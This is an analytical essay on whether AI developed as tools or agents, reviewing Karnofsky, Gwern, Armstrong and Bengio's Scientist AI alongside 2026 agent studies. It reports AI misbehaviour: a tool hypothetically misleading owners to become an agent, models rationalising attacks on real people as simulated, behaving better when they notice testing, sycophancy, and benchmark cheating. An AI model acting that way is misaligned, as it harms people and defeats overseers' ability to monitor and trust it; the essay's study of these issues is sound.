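Karnofsky's separability claim holds up well as a claim about code. In a scaffold, the model's calculation and the execution of its output are on different lines, so anyone who controls the software can delete the execution and leave a system that only produces text. Tallinn's point about the "master" program holds up equally well, because a scaffold is such a program, and anyone who can call the model can write a short one.

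Separating the abilities is harder. Karnofsky's tool worked from a fixed body of data, but a coding model's tenth edit may depend on what happened when it tested the ninth. If it can't run the tests, it has to guess their results. Chai and Railton argue that acting on an expectation is always a kind of experiment, because the outcome can contradict the expectation. A model that can't act therefore has less information, and may report a worse plan than it would have reached by acting. A person can run every test for it, but that takes time.

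In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued that a tool might recommend turning itself into an agent. A tool looking for the best way to reach a goal would work with its owner's resources, which include the AI itself. Because the AI is smart and may be able to improve itself, the best plan for almost any goal would be to turn it into an agent with that goal. The plan might not include this step explicitly. The change could be a side effect, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool so often, and follow it so faithfully, that it was in effect in charge. Armstrong added that, depending on its preferences, the tool might even mislead people about this part of the plan.

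One can object that a tool which hides its plan so that people will release it already has a goal in the world, and is therefore an agent. That explains the concealment, but a system without such a goal could still rank "let this system run the project" first because that was the most effective option. If it was honest, it would print the suggestion at the top of its list, and a person could reject it.

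A commenter on Armstrong's post thought it would be enough to tell a tool to do some finite task "and stop", since building an agent would disobey that instruction. The reply was that a tool can suggest a plan and stop as instructed, and the plan can still make it an agent. Someone else asked how to keep people from making a tool more agent-like when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". The scaffolds fit that description better than Armstrong's scenario, since people wrote them without needing a tool's recommendation.

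In 2021, when a LessWrong user asked how Karnofsky's post had aged, Gwern answered that systems such as GPT-3 had shown the line between tools and agents to be "very slippery and unprincipled". He thought it would be hard to keep agency from arising within any system of interesting ability, and compared it to security holes, which software has by default. This might happen in a text predictor because writers have goals. A network that predicts their writing well has to model those goals, and a prompt can then make it continue the text as a person with such goals would.

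*FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, by the commenter who offered the calculator as a test of toolness, accepts most of this but denies that it makes the predictor itself an agent. A goal-agnostic system meets both conditions of that test. It has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, and a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being dangerous. To show why the definition needs both conditions, the author describes a switch between two programs, one that does nothing and one that pursues the worst outcomes it can find. The combined system has no unconditional preferences, but one of its two settings is disastrous. A language model is more like a switch with an astronomical number of positions, very few of them disastrous, and the prompt selects the position.

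On this account a system can be more or less of a tool, because "negligible" is not a single number and because systems differ in how easily someone can find a bad setting. The weak point is the assumption of random sampling, since people look for prompts that make a model pursue a goal competently. The author accepts that a strong predictor conditioned to produce catastrophe would produce it, but hopes users will avoid extreme optimisers because these tend to do something other than what the user wanted. The *FAQ* gives a probability of about 70% that there are roughly goal-agnostic designs that people could use for strongly superhuman work, with the industry drifting towards them. But the author excluded systems trained by reinforcement learning on sparse or distant rewards, and a model rewarded for finishing long tasks looks a good deal like one of those.

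### The cauldron and the four missing components

Yudkowsky had warned that the pseudocode named four components without explaining how they would work. One was the part for working out what the user wants, and someone answering West's question on LessWrong thought language models had made this look much easier than MIRI had expected. They recalled a talk Soares had given about six years earlier, which used the Disney story in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares had explained that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about. He had also explained that the broom was trying to maximize the probability that the cauldron was full, so it always had a reason to add more water and to resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

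The user asked whether anybody doubted that a robot controlled by a language model could soon fill a cauldron on request without flooding anything, and stop when told. The user argued that ChatGPT already handled most instructions with that sort of common sense, and that if the story had been right about how hard it is to point a general system at an ordinary goal, GPT-4 should have been making stupidly literal mistakes constantly. The user added that worries about power-seeking and deception remained valid.

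One commenter suggested that PaLM-SayCan, a Google project that linked a language model to a robot, was already an early example. Another attributed language models' common sense to imitation, saying that a model trained on human writing learns that "fill the cauldron" ordinarily means filling it and then stopping. The same commenter warned that models learn to refuse dangerous requests only in a later stage of training, which seemed rather imperfect. A third thought that a program with an explicit goal was in some ways easier to predict than ChatGPT, which might pick up deception from its training data and show people only some of what it was doing.

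Language models have largely supplied the part that understands requests, though a model may understand a request and still not keep to it. They have also supplied much of the planner. A model can come up with a workable plan without checking every alternative, and Mythos 5 followed a strategy of its own over many steps. But that strategy supports Yudkowsky's remark that people who set a goal cannot tell what sort of plan they will get. The component that predicts consequences is implicit, spread through the network, so people cannot take it out and check it separately, as they could have with Karnofsky's `predict` function.

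The fit is weakest for explanations. Models explain themselves fluently, but Karnofsky required an account of the actual calculation that would let a person judge the plan. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, read the reasoning that several models wrote down during simulated reruns of AISI's incident. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 often justified carrying on by asserting, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. In an earlier analysis of a separate incident of its own, Anthropic noted that the model's invalid reasoning made its behaviour look justified, so monitoring software would probably not have flagged it.

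### Whether a tool has a reason to deceive

Karnofsky expected no deliberate deception from a tool because nothing in its instructions told it to maximise anything in the world. Chatbots usually don't meet that condition, even when they can only converse, because their developers train them partly on people's ratings, which favours answers for their effect on the reader.

Flattery is one likely result. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that when people asked for advice, 11 leading models affirmed their actions 50% more than humans did, including when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. Participants still rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains on such reactions, or wants customers to return, therefore has an incentive to keep the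 flattery.

A model can flatter its reader without any plan to influence them, so this is not quite the trickery that Karnofsky ruled out. But his safety case relied on people reading a report and deciding whether to act on it, and a report that leans towards what they want to hear is a poor basis for that decision. The flattery also partly fits Yudkowsky's forecast that designers would end up scoring explanations by their effect on the listener. He expected them to reward explanations for being easy to understand, though, and many have rewarded the listener's approval instead.

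Answers can mislead in other ways. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models directly whether the person under attack was real and found 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the replies. Every model tested used some of them, Mythos 5 most often. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated, which would have made the attack permissible, whereas careless mistakes should have favoured both conclusions. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", but Tech Times UK reports that they could not establish whether the reasoning caused the behaviour or only justified a strategy already under way. The models also had an agent's unfinished task in their context when they answered, so this is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots than the flattery study is.

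### Questioning a system before letting it act

Karnofsky suggested testing a proposed goal on a tool before giving it to an agent. A developer could try something similar with a language model by asking what it thinks of an action and connecting the scaffold only if its answers are good. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) and the accompanying technical report give a reason to distrust that test. The researchers gave Mythos 5 increasing amounts of evidence that its target was a real person outside the exercise. In some trials they asked it about the attack, and in others they let it continue its task with simulated tools.

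With about four additions to the evidence, most of the model's answers called the attack harmful and out of bounds, but its attack rate did not fall even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that this would hurt real people. The wording of the question mattered, since only three models showed a clear gap when the researchers simply asked whether the person was real. The questions and the tasks were in separate trials, so the result does not mean that a model stated the harm and then attacked in the same run.

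This counts against using interviews as a safety test. It counts less against Karnofsky's own version, in which people would examine the plan itself instead of asking the system's opinion of it. The simulated runs did something close to that, and they exposed the attacks. But a model may recognise a simulation, which is why Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison. They also suspected that Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model that did not attack, behaved better partly because it noticed it was being tested.

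### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is trying to build something close to Karnofsky's tool by changing how the system learns. He launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The organisation's design, Scientist AI, comes from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which identifies three properties of agents, namely intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would have intelligence but very little ability to act and no goals. It is meant to speed up science, serve as a guardrail on other AIs and help researchers build smarter AI safely.

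*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design whose core is a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. In terms of Karnofsky's pseudocode, the plan is to build `predict` on its own and leave the choice of action to ordinary code that people can audit.

Before training, software rewrites the source material so that an author's claim X becomes a record that the author claimed X on a certain date. It records only things like direct measurements, proofs and program outputs as facts. The Predictor then has to treat the truth of X as one possible explanation for the claim. A language model asked about X tends to continue the text as a person might, whereas the Predictor should estimate how likely X is to be true. On harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements and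 the Predictor gives each a probability, which leaves a chain of reasoning for people to inspect. A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

The central rule is that training must never use the effects of the system's answers as a reward. The Predictor may forecast what people will do after reading its answer, but training never reinforces it for getting them to do anything. This would remove the incentive to flatter. The design also bears on Viliam_Bur's example of a patient who made a forecast of death come true by reading it. It treats releasing a forecast as an intervention with effects of its own. If several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, the surrounding code chooses between them by explicit rules.

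The main result so far is a theorem. It limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose answers would lead to a given harm despite the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those with about the same training error, before training favours any of them, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, and that C is small because nothing in training favours such answers. The safety case depends much more on those two arguments than on the multiplication. The paper also specifies what the rewriting of sources must achieve but gives no algorithm for doing it.

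The authors address several objections. One is that any capable system with a lasting goal, even accurate prediction, will seek power to achieve it. They answer that training never rewards the Predictor for making the world easier to predict. Another is that the network might contain a hidden optimiser that explains itself coherently but slightly distorts the answers that matter for safety. They concede that the Explainer could miss beliefs the network cannot put into words, but argue that the optimiser would need a coordinated pattern of errors, which training penalises.

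The older criticisms of tool AI also apply to the Predictor. Gwern argued that systems that learn by acting will outperform those that only compute, and the central rule forbids the Predictor to learn that way. Tallinn's master program would also work on the Predictor, since the guarantees do not stop anyone from building an agent around it. The argument covers neither such agents nor deliberate misuse. LawZero itself plans to combine non-agentic systems with agents. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes a non-agentic system that would watch the models companies already run, judge what they are about to do and block it if necessary.

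## Whether AI developed as tools or as agents

Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would replace tools because people would pay more for agents and because agents would be more intelligent. It seems fair to treat both arguments as forecasts, although he has revised the essay many times and some of it could be hindsight. Most of the research it cites dates from 2015 to 2019, before chatbots. In 2020 or later he added a remark about GPT-3 imitating agents, and in 2023 or later a footnote about human raters misjudging GPT-4's answers, but neither argument depends on these additions.

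### The cost of waiting for a person

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, and a machine does the rest *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

However large *k* becomes, this never exceeds 1/*h*. The limit is 2 times if people take up half the time, and 10 times if they take up a tenth. Gwern's example was a high-frequency trading program. If a human overseer causes half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the program can make it trade more than twice as fast.

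The pressure to remove the person grows as the AI improves. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, 10 of which are human review. If an AI does the other 90 hours of work ten times faster, the job takes 19 hours, and dropping the review would make it about twice as fast. If the AI is a hundred times faster, the job takes 10.9 hours, and dropping the review would make it about twelve times as fast.

Gwern found the same pattern in "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games. Gwern expected people to prefer agents generally "unless they're considerably worse", though he thought regulation or the fear of rare disasters might slow adoption.

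The limit is looser when work can run in parallel, because someone reviewing one agent's output can leave five others running. The reviewer's attention then becomes the main constraint. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, describes a study in which coding agents greatly increased the amount of code but not the amount of finished software. Review delays rose by 49%, which cancelled the time saved in writing code. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, also calls review the next bottleneck. Companies facing these delays had a strong reason to review less, but they evidently still thought the code needed checking.

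### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern's second argument is that a system learns more efficiently if it can choose its own examples. Suppose it has to find the point between 0 and 1 where the answer to some question changes from no to yes. If the examples are chosen at random, it needs roughly 1/ε of them to locate the point to within ε. If it chooses each example, it can halve the remaining interval every time and needs only about log₂(1/ε) examples. For an accuracy of one in a thousand, that is ten examples instead of about a thousand.

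He also pointed to AlphaGo, a program that first learned the board game Go by predicting the moves in human games. This training brought it to professional level, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that had not come up in human games.

Gwern's "trivial proof" generalises the point. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool. The set of agents therefore includes every tool, and the best member of a larger set is at least as good as the best member of a smaller one:

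max *V*(agents) ≥ max *V*(tools),

where *V* measures performance. Gwern stated two assumptions. The agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it must look far enough ahead for exploration to pay off. The proof also compares the best possible systems, whereas a company with a fixed budget might find a good tool easier to train than a good agent. And it permits a tie, as Gwern acknowledged.

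A bigger problem with using this against Karnofsky is that Gwern counted far more things as actions. His list includes a neural network giving more weight to some parts of its input, as every chatbot does. Karnofsky's definition of a tool allowed that too, so only actions outside the computation, such as running an experiment, count against the default claim. Gwern also suggested that Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, might be a "secret agent", since Google tests changes on its users to increase traffic and advertising revenue. By that definition, neither Google Maps nor most other commercial software is a tool, and Karnofsky's prediction would cover very little.

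Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, offered a different objection in 2023. He accepted that agents were useful and that people would build them. But he thought intelligence came mainly from the amount of computation used in training, and that nothing used computation as well as predicting a fixed body of data. A system can't take trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. He called the resulting predictor an "intelligence forklift", which accounted for 99.9% of the computation in a model such as GPT-3.5. Further training and prompting added a light adapter that turned it into a chatbot or an agent. Kokotajlo replied that people could very easily turn a predictor into an agent and that competition would push them to do it.

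Barak and Gwern disagree less than this suggests. Gwern himself called reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but defended it as a way to learn to control complex things. They disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds once a model has learned to predict.

### From chatbots to agents

GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) only continued text, but people almost immediately tried to make them take actions. Gwern recalled that somebody had connected GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of OpenAI opening it to programmers in June 2020. ChatGPT then made conversation the usual way to use a language model. In the spring of 2023, AutoGPT, a scaffold that let a model set its own subtasks, attracted a lot of attention but worked poorly. A LessWrong commenter wrote that language models showed a lack of agency that alignment theorists had not predicted. Gwern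 disagreed, saying that developers were adding more agency because it made the models more useful.

METR, the testing group formerly known as ARC Evals, measures how far this has gone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model in a scaffold six times on every task and fits a curve that amounts to

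P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ).

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *b* sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as *t* increases, and *H* is the value of *t* at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. *H* measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
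|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The later figures are rough. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cheating caused a worse problem in June, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 if it left those runs out, and over 270 if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

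METR added much longer tasks for its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

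Outside analyses support the trend in METR's time horizons more than the exact values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing the latest figure by 2.3 would still leave about 17 hours, compared with four minutes for GPT-4. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

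### What reinforcement learning added

If Barak's adapter is light, putting much more computation into it should bring only modest gains. The evidence from 2025 partly fits this. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that scaling up reinforcement learning would produce eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but it did not. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, so progress had sped up without a very large jump.

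*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable fraction of spending on computation. Growth had not slowed by November, since doubling every 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase each year. If reinforcement learning does take a sizeable share of computation, Barak's figure of 99.9% for prediction no longer holds.

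The gains are also largest where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. One would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning were adding something that prediction had not supplied. But the comparison isn't controlled, because companies also improved the underlying predictors and the scaffolds over the same period.

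Even a light adapter can matter a great deal over a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the model can't recover from a mistake. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of its tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish 90%. So prediction may well supply most of a model's knowledge, as Barak thought, while a comparatively small amount of further training determines whether it can work alone.

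### How much people still do

Millions of people now use agents. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. The company opened them on 2 December 2026 to subscribers paying $20 a month. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse, Meta's agent, in six weeks.

The change is clearest in programming. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex, the company's coding and office agent, had more than 5 million weekly users as of June. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for work inside OpenAI. More than 10% of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who had asked for a task that would take an experienced person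 over eight hours had risen almost tenfold since January.

Anthropic said in an October securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

AI can write most of a company's code and still need human supervision. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code too, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks lasting up to a few days, while people set the priorities and judge the results.

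OpenAI has also estimated how often its agents finish research tasks with no human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These rates show where people stepped in, but not how often they approved individual steps.

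Real work is also harder than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam used the two companies' internal data to calculate the horizon on real work for a success rate of 80%. Naam's figures were about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while projections from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. People therefore still have good reason to check these agents' work on anything important.

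### Kokotajlo's test

Kokotajlo's test under West's post runs until April 2028, and he loses only if all its conditions hold. Two have already failed. The leading systems are not "basically autocomplete" in any ordinary sense, because they run programs, read the results and change their approach, even though they still produce one token at a time. They can also take long series of actions with no person in the loop, as METR's tests require.

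The condition about online learning is closer to holding. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* describes the usual arrangement, in which a model permanently stops learning once developers have trained and released it. An agent can keep notes and use them later, which looks like learning to an observer, but its network doesn't change. Kokotajlo's phrase most naturally refers to changes in the network, and in that sense agents still don't learn online.

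Kokotajlo made an exception in case coordination slowed agentic AGI, but he doesn't need it, because no agreement stopped OpenAI or its rivals from selling agents. OpenAI did write in September that whether to pursue rapid self-improvement should depend on preserving human control and on democratic choices.

Kokotajlo has therefore almost certainly avoided losing, more than a year before the deadline. That does not fully vindicate his broader claim that AI was heading towards the kind of agents MIRI had worried about. Those agents would have had lasting goals that people couldn't revise, and the test did not cover goals.

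### The default claim in 2023 and in 2026

In April 2023 the default claim described the best systems well. They answered questions, and attempts to make them do more mostly failed. But this gave Karnofsky only weak support, because he had predicted that a system capable of acting would usually report instead. GPT-4, with a time horizon of four minutes, could hardly have been anything but a tool, so its behaviour revealed little about whether developers would choose tools or agents once they could build either.

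By December 2026, the leading companies had chosen agents for their most demanding work. Chatbots remain common and people still review a great deal, but these companies no longer write software and do research mainly with programs that recommend an action and wait. The 2012 "tool AI" prediction was about AGI, so later systems could in principle still bear it out, but it has failed as a guide to the most AGI-like systems so far.

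Competition explains the direction of this change better than its timing. AI companies were already rivals in 2023, when agents were too unreliable to be very useful. That is consistent with Gwern's forecast, since he expected people to choose agents unless the agents were considerably worse. This exception makes the forecast hard to refute, because any tool's continued use can be attributed to agents not being good enough yet. But he also expected people to stop taking part in the work as their contributions came to matter less than the delay they caused. At OpenAI, agents finish far more checkable work alone than they did in March, while people still choose the research directions, and METR's results suggest that models remain weak at that kind of judgement.

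People turn to agents for convenience as well as because of rivalry. Gwern observed that people want to arrive without driving more than they want good advice from Google Maps, and a company could profit from meeting that demand even if it had no competitors. Karnofsky had answered the worry about a race for power by discussing reckless programmers, but many of the people who adopted agents were customers who wanted an errand done.
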